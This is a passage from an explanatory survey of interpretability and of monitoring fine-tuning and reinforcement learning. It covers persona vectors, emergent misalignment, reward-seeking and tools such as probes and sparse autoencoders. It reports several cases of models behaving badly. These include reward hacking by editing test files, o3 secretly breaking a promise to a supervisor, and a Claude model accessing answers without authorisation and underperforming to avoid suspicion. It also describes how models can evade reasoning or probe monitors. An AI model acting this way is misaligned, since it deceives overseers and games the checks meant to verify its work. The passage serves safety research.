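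This may explain why the damage spreads. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and a model learns to imitate them. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. That character also has opinions on money, power and other people, so strengthening it changes the model's answers on those subjects too. The steering results support this explanation, although the ten features don't account for everything. Different data sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of them.

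The toxic persona feature also signaled problems that ordinary tests missed. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation rose substantially while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, though that model also scored zero on the main misalignment test.

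Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was and had prompts that produced it, and because the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they repeated the first step with the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so a patient reader might have found them without knowing what to look for. Confirming that these features caused the behaviour still required a test for that behaviour.

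Some features change only because of the subject of the data, such as cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up its comparison so that these changes cancel out, then uses the remaining features to trace the misalignment back to training examples.

### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues had to search a huge dictionary for features related to character. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which instead start from a named trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find a direction for the trait from a description alone. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't.

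Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a close variant in detail in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They combined each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model would start its answer, which gave 150 sets of activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite.

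direction = (average with the trait − average without it) / length of that difference

To track the trait during fine-tuning, they ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations. They then multiplied each component of the average by the matching component of the direction and added the products to get a score. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activations move from (1, 2) to (2, 4). The score rises from 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so the model has moved 2.2 along the trait direction.

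When fine-tuning moves a model further along a vector, the model's behaviour tends to change more. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning on text by an evil character with fine-tuning on incorrect advice. The model trained on the evil character's text moved further along the "evil" vector and behaved more evilly.

A developer can also score the data before training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran data sets from four subjects through the base model and measured the activations along eight persona vectors. The more wrong the answers in a data set were, the higher it scored on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. These three traits also changed most when the researchers trained the model on the data. A developer could therefore flag a suspicious data set using only the base model.

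Movement along a persona vector, even the "evil" one, may also partly reflect fine-tuning in general, which is a less worrying explanation. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 24 different traits and recorded the direction in which each version moved. About half the length of each movement lay along a single direction shared by all 24. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not move the model in opposite directions.

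Nghiem and colleagues measured how often this causes false alarms. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on several data sets and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They used some of the data sets to fit a formula that predicts the percentage of misaligned answers from movements in the activations, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from other data sets, 217 of them dangerous. The last column shows how often a random dangerous checkpoint got a higher prediction than a random safe one.

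| What the prediction uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | Dangerous ranked above safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking | 1.8% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 93.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 76.3% |

The single persona vector ranks checkpoints well but raises too many false alarms. Using seven traits helps because harmless and harmful fine-tuning can shift a model by similar amounts but along different combinations of traits. Seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters as well as their number. On a separate safety test, the seven-trait predictions explained about 83% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.827).

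The predictions gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in four. Developers can use it mainly to choose which checkpoints to put through a full behavioural test, which takes more time and compute. It also needs recalibrating when the training method changes. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA, and it missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when they trained all the weights instead. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

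Persona vectors can also help to limit a trait. After training, a developer can subtract the vector from the activations whenever the model runs. Alternatively, the developer can add the vector during training. If flattering examples would normally push the model two units along the "sycophancy" vector, and the developer adds those two units artificially, the weights should change less to fit the examples. Once the developer stops adding the vector, the model should flatter less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning, though it might still have learned the trait in a form that the vector doesn't capture.

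Another approach removes a direction from the activations throughout training, so that the model can't use it to fit the data. Minder's team tried this with the traces of false facts, but it weakened the traces only modestly, and the investigator found the fine-tuning harder to identify in only one of three models. Goodfire had similar trouble with its "pirate" direction.

### Testing the test models

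Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually by fine-tuning a finished assistant on a narrow set of examples. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how the models are altered. They built 61 models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion weights each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

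The team taught each quirk in seven ways. Six of them trained a finished assistant on example conversations, invented documents that mention the quirk indirectly, or pairs of preferred and rejected responses, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, worked the quirk into the data for OLMo's normal preference training, so the model learned it along with everything else.

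A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the realistic version's. The quirks also had to stay hidden on unrelated prompts, where they appeared in only 0.14% of responses on average.

They then tried to uncover the quirks with four tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that allows for differences between layers. Success varied widely between models that had the same quirk and showed it equally often. The realistic version was the hardest or second hardest to interpret in essentially every comparison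 using oracles or steering, though not always with the logit lens. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed by quirk or base model.

The team also made 96 "students". Each started as a clean model and learned the quirk by imitating the responses of a model that already had it. Teacher and student came from different model families, to avoid subliminal learning. For the activation oracles, the average success rates were:

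| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Realistic preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on a model. A student model that learns the behaviour from its teacher's ordinary writing doesn't pick up that mark. If they are right, some of the success of earlier tests came from detecting strange training data rather than the behaviour itself.

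Adding unrelated data had less effect in the tests by Szablewski and colleagues than in those by Minder's team. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. The results may differ because the two studies used different tools. They may also differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, while in the earlier tests the added data also weakened what some models had learned.

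Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences between methods. Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders changed the results only slightly, although these models were among the hardest to interpret, which left less room for the results to vary. Changing how the team produced the training data had a larger effect. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on examples from existing data sets.

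The experiment covered small models and harmless quirks, and it didn't test crosscoders or persona vectors. But the emergent misalignment models come from the kind of narrow fine-tuning that made quirks easier to find, so a tool that works on those models may do much worse on a tendency that a model picks up in normal post-training. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the preference stage, and they expect a quirk learned earlier in training to be even harder to detect.

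Their best results also generally required the original model for comparison. A developer can keep a checkpoint from before any stage of training, but an outside auditor often has only the finished model.

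## Observing reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, so each update also changes the text it will learn from next. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes much of the instability of this training to its constantly changing data.

The grader's score also carries little information. A model may run dozens of commands to repair a program, then receive a 1 if the tests pass or a 0 if they fail. The score doesn't record how the model reached that result. Checking tasks and graders beforehand doesn't catch every flaw, and a model may find a shortcut halfway through a run.

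### How a habit spreads during a run

In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the failing ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25. It reinforces both passing attempts equally, even if one repaired the program and the other edited the test file.

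A shortcut that the model never tries can't earn a reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that what a model explores determines what the reward function can evaluate.

How often a shortcut appears at the start also affects how fast it spreads. Take a model that chooses between an honest method and a shortcut, and let p be the share of attempts that use the shortcut. The log-odds of the shortcut are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the simplest version of the training rule, each step changes them on average by

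step size × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of shortcut − average reward of honest method)

The value of p × (1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so the same reward advantage moves the log-odds about 25 times as fast at 50%. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, even though the tasks and the grader stay the same.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies such "rich-get-richer" effects, and also studies the model's state just before reinforcement learning in its own right. This gives developers a reason to test that checkpoint for rare shortcuts as well as common ones. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut that the model uses 1% of the time.

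### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish it from reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader and does what it expects the grader to reward.

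According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may do excellent and honest work as long as it expects the grader to reward that. This makes reward-seeking harder to notice, and more worrying once the grader is absent or mistaken.

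Developers can record several things during a run that bear on both:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of attempts, including commands | An edited test file, a search for the grading script | Cheating that looks like ordinary work |
| Written reasoning | The reasons a model writes down | Reasons it acts on without writing them down |
| Reward next to a separate measure of quality | A grader that rewards something other than good work | Flaws that both measures share |
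| Activations | Information that is absent from the text | Anything that no probe or feature dictionary covers |
| Checkpoints | When in the run a behaviour appeared | Changes between the saved copies |

Comparing reward with quality is the simplest of these checks. Suppose the share of programs that pass the grader's tests rises from 60% to 90% during a run, while the share that pass a second set, which the grader doesn't use, rises only from 58% to 65%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 25. The model may be cheating, or it may be writing code that happens to suit the grader's tests, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

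Keeping the second set of tests secret can be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues found that some checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, searched for the grader and read it in up to a third of attempts on tasks they designed to measure reward-seeking.

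### What written reasoning shows

Many models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can search this reasoning for mentions of graders. In one test, a late checkpoint of o3 had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and it answered 4.

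Anthropic's models have produced similar reasoning. Snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their output accordingly. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic reported both cases in the system cards that accompany its models.

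Such a transcript is good evidence that the model can represent its grader and reason about it. The Mythos Preview case also shows why reward alone is a poor guide, since the model gave up some of its score to avoid attention. But researchers publish the clearest transcripts, and a few examples don't show how common the reasoning is or how much it affects the model's behavior.

On the reward-seeking tasks, two checkpoints of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39 to 42%. The model therefore targeted the grader without mentioning it in at least 7% of transcripts, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those.

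The opposite error is also possible, because a model may discuss the grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway. Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action in any clear way. To find out whether the grader affected the action, researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had expected the grader to reward something else.

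Developers could also make written reasoning less informative by training on it. If they penalise every mention of the grader, the model may stop mentioning the grader but still tailor its output to it, just as a model trained against a probe can learn to evade it.

### Evidence from activations

Activations can contain signs of grader awareness that the written reasoning lacks. When Anthropic ran an activation monitor on training attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, it found such signs in about 5% of sampled attempts, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This shows awareness of grading, which a model could have without acting on it.

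Anthropic used probes on a later model, Claude Fable 5, and found that it represents easy-to-exploit and hard-to-exploit tasks differently. The difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The steering result suggests that the model was using this representation to earn reward. Steering can also lower a model's score by disrupting its processing in general, so the most convincing test would compare this result with the effect of equally strong steering in an unrelated direction.

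### Changing what a model expects the grader to reward

When a grader rewards exactly what developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intent behaves identically to one that follows the grader. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues taught copies of the same model opposite facts about the grader, then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 read a prompt that set a grader's preference against a user's, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the user's style. A false claim may also be too implausible for a model to accept when it reads it in a prompt. The team therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as though a claim were true:

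1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Have a language model turn this into about 4,600 documents for each party, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what each party prefers. They don't show an AI acting on the preferences, which the model could simply imitate.
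3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses list comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the other party prefers them

If the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means the two parties have about equal influence.

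The documents describe two parties with opposing preferences because describing only one caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and so used list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only the grader's preferences might assume that users share them, and follow them to please the users.

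For most comparisons, the team measured the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a behaviour that already occurs 98% of the time can rise by at most two percentage points. In log-odds, a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70, and a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41.

To test the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team points out that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, but it also means a single score can indicate the wrong party. Changes between checkpoints are safer to interpret, because any bias in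 the documents affects every checkpoint.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The team compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) in six pairs. Each pair had three coding styles and two versions of the documents, so the team fine-tuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

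Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other three parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown as well. The rise in the grader's advantage was clear on short Python tasks, but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks with a moral dilemma.

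Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the test using honesty instead. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts for each figure.

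| Checkpoint | Documents with a grader that rewards finishing | Documents with a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user.

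The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it was given any of the documents, so these figures don't show that the documents taught it to lie. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. So the late checkpoint could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. The early checkpoint became more honest after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty so much.

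The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

### Models trained to cheat

A further test used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. The grader accepted any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

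Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi did, which fits these results. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way of cheating.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader gap could warn a developer that a run is rewarding unintended behaviour. They haven't tried this during a live run, and it would take considerable work because measuring the gap requires fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint.

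### A failed replication

The o3 result comes from a single run of a model whose checkpoints outsiders can't obtain. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so other researchers can repeat the experiment on it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated it during a training course and found no such effect.

Reinforcement learning may not have made Olmo 3 seek reward. The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so one could show the effect without the other. But the method may also have missed the effect in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a zero on a new model could come from a poor set-up. Even a model that can recite the invented facts when asked may not recall them while working on a task. vigji published the code, documents and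 outputs, so others can check for such a problem.

The two experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't establish how often it does. The o3 result also calls for caution because the tasks were mostly short and the fine-tuned copies may differ from the original checkpoints in unintended ways. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted the facts.

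### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Measuring a trait at several checkpoints can show that it became more common, but not why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most discussion of these pressures has been qualitative, which makes rival explanations hard to test. Van der Weij and colleagues also checked the framework against real training pipelines.

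The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking. For example, if a run has 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, training has 10,000 chances to reinforce a trick that works only on that kind, and as many to reinforce a habit of working out what the grader checks. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets 100 chances, while the general habit still gets 10,000.

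This complicates a standard remedy for shortcuts, which is to vary the training environment. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. Putting the coin in different places would penalise that shortcut, but not an agent that works out what earns reward, because that agent would follow the coin anywhere. Variety therefore removes shortcuts that depend on one setting, but may strengthen the shortcut of working out what earns reward, which works in every setting.

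*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, reached a similar hypothesis and examined how rare reward-seeking can be at the start of training and still take over. The boundary between the conditions where it does and does not take over is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability raises the variety needed for reward-seeking to take over by about the same factor. Real training has many influences that the toy model leaves out.

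A reader of *Physics of RL* concluded that working across many environments isn't what defines reward-seeking. Arithmetic also works in many environments, and developers want models to have that skill. The objection limits what a developer can conclude from the prediction but doesn't refute it. If varied training makes a model better at everything, some of the improvement will come from useful general skills, so developers still need a test, such as the grader gap, to distinguish those skills from reward-seeking.

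### Locating what reinforcement learning changed

Most of this evidence is about behaviour. Researchers could use model diffing to compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, as they do with fine-tuning, but few have followed a model's internals through a run.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) partly locates the source of gains from reinforcement learning by testing which of a model's functions accounts for them. The models were small search agents, which look things up before answering a question, and reinforcement learning had raised their accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. Selvendran divided their work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either the original model or the trained one could fill each role, and Selvendran measured the accuracy of all 16 combinations.

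The method then divides the total gain between the roles by calculating Shapley values. A role's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which one could replace the old model with the new one. Here is a made-up example with only two roles:

| New model does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither role | 20% |
| Reasoning only | 24% |
| Answer extraction only | 30% |
| Both | 44% |

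Replacing the reasoning adds 4 points if done first and 14 if done second, so its share of the gain is the average, 9. Replacing answer extraction adds 10 points if done first and 20 if done second, so its share is 15. The shares add up to the total gain of 24 points.

In the real agents, better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. Smaller base models depended more on reasoning and decisions improving together. A developer who saw only the rise in accuracy might have assumed that the agents had learned to search better. The method narrows the search for a mechanism, but it doesn't reveal which weights or features changed.

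Researchers use the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, to find stages in pretraining. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory behind it to reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that an agent will start with simple strategies that perform poorly and move on to complex ones that perform well. In a gridworld, a simple game played on a grid of squares, the agent's regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) dropped in sudden steps, and the coefficient rose at the same points. This suggests that reinforcement learning can have distinct internal stages, but a gridworld agent is very different from a language model.

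There is little literature on observing reinforcement learning in language models. None of the section headings in the long survey by Barez and colleagues names reinforcement learning or reward models. Such research may still exist, but the survey gives separate sections to much narrower subjects, such as a rarely used alternative to the standard neural network design. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, similarly sees "a lot of empty space" in the open literature on post-training as a whole. Lambert also says that complete post-training at the scale of the leading models is quickly becoming less accessible because it requires so many resources.

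Reward models are a promising target for this kind of work. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single score instead of a prediction for the next word. That layer typically multiplies each of the final activations by a weight and adds the results. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers could therefore divide most of the score between features:

feature's contribution to the score = feature's strength × match between its direction and the scoring weights

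For example, a feature for "agrees with the user" with a strength of 2 and a match of 0.3 would add 0.6 to the score. Shapira and colleagues found, without examining the models' internals, that reward models sometimes prefer responses that repeat a user's mistake. This kind of analysis could help explain why, and a developer could run it before the language model starts learning from the scores. The analysis would miss any preference that no feature in the dictionary represents. It also isn't useful when the grader is a short program that compares answers, because people can read the program.

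## Analysing the finished model

Once training ends, the weights stop changing. Researchers can then run the same prompt as often as they like, read any activation, change it and watch what happens to the output. Most interpretability research takes place at this stage, and most of it uses one of these methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations with labels | A score for one chosen property | It detects something that only accompanies the property |
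| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a lot of text, without labels | A dictionary of features | The features depend on how the dictionary was trained |
| Activation patching and circuit tracing | Matched prompts, or a prompt and a simplified copy of the model | The components behind an answer | It misses backups, or the copy works differently from the model |
| Translation into text | The activations at one token | Words or a description | The description is fluent but wrong |

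### Probes

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations. This still takes very little computation compared with running the model, so developers can run a probe on every token.

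A probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples. If the lies in its training set are mostly about chemistry and the true statements mostly about geography, a probe meant to detect lies may instead detect chemistry. Testing it on lies about other subjects would expose the mistake.

A large probe can also memorise its examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving every word a random label, training the same probe on those labels, and comparing the results. If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its success may come mostly from memorising words. If it scores only 70% on random labels, the activations probably represent parts of speech. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses this information.

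### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. In the standard version, training lowers this total:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The second term keeps most features at zero, but it can also distort the dictionary. Suppose a model represents "red" in one number and "square" in another, and a red square gives (3, 4). Separate features for colour and shape need strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single "red square" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of only 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, but the combined feature has a smaller penalty. If red squares are common in the text, training may produce the combined feature even though the model handles colour and shape separately.

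Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries of features that work almost equally well, depending partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose showed this in 2025 by training them on the same Llama 3 activations from different random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only around 30% were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of what the model uses. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary might therefore find one in another. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and "dead" features that never activate.

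Heap and colleagues reported a more basic problem in 2025, after training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. These predictions were about as accurate as those for features from trained models.

Even a network with random weights gives each word its own pattern of activations, so dictionary learning can find a readable feature for "bank" in an untrained network. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence about what training taught a model. Stronger evidence comes from changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts.

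Dictionaries also leave a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much by replacing the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers tended to miss this because they reported the raw rise in loss. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training. The estimate is two years old, and newer dictionaries may leave out less.

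A probe may be the better tool when researchers already know what they want to detect. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, as with the "toxic persona" feature that helped explain emergent misalignment.

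### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component affects an answer. Researchers copy its activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. Take these two prompts:

- Clean prompt: "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome".
- Corrupted prompt: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris".

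The steps, with made-up numbers, are as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and save all the activations. Measure the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Say this is 4.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The difference is now −4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last token with its saved output from the clean run. The rest of the model runs as normal. Say the difference rises to 2.
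4. Calculate how much of the gap this one change closed:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75%

5. Repeat for every other component and position. Most will restore almost nothing. Suppose an early MLP layer restores 60% at the last token of the landmark's name and nothing at the end of the prompt.

A likely explanation is that the early MLP layer looks up the landmark's location, and the attention head later moves it to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it. Patching both at once would test this. If the head carries the MLP's information, patching both should restore much less than the sum of their separate effects (60% + 75%).

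The reverse test puts the head's Eiffel Tower output into the Colosseum run. Suppose the difference falls only from 4 to 3. The head can change the answer to "Rome" by itself, but the model barely depends on it, probably because other heads carry the same information. Someone who ran only the reverse test would conclude that the head is unimportant.

The experiment shows only that, for these two prompts, this head can carry the information that separates Rome from Paris, and that the model has a backup for it. It doesn't show how the early layer finds the location. It also can't detect a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as one that marks the next word as a city. To find such a component, researchers would need a different second prompt, such as "The Colosseum was built in the year".

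A large model has too many components to patch one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two original runs and one calculation of gradients:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score

This approximation assumes the effect is proportional to the change, so it can be badly wrong for large changes. Researchers usually use it to choose components, then measure their effects by patching them directly.

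### Tracing a circuit of features

Patching a whole component doesn't show what information it carries. To trace individual features, researchers often use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a component's output from its input. They replace the model's components with transcoders to get a simplified copy, then follow how one feature raises or lowers the activation of later features. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) did this for GPT-2, using separate transcoders for the MLP layers, for which positions each attention head attends to, and for what information it copies.

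*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In this trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

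That last test matters because a simplified copy may reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Lindsey's team changed the features in the original model, so the result is evidence about that model. They report that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Translating activations into text

Someone has to read and label the features in a circuit, which takes time. Newer methods produce words directly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a middle layer's activations make the model more likely to produce later. On the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas" before "Austin" appears.

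A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number would change if each earlier number changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, but some positions are very noisy and distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a fix called the J++ lens, which sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and learns a weight for each one. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. In their early tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the J-lens at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

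A lens produces single words, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
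3. Reinforcement learning trains both, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the real ones.

A description earns a high reward only if it contains information about the activations. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, and they revealed guesses the model had made about a user, such as the user's gender or occupation.

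However, the reward does not require a description to be true or readable. If "a worried nurse is asking about a dose" helps the reconstructor, the verbaliser can earn a good reward even if the model represents only "worried" and "dose". The two copies could also learn to use words with meanings other than their ordinary ones, which would mislead a person reading them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

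### Why behaviour tests are weaker now

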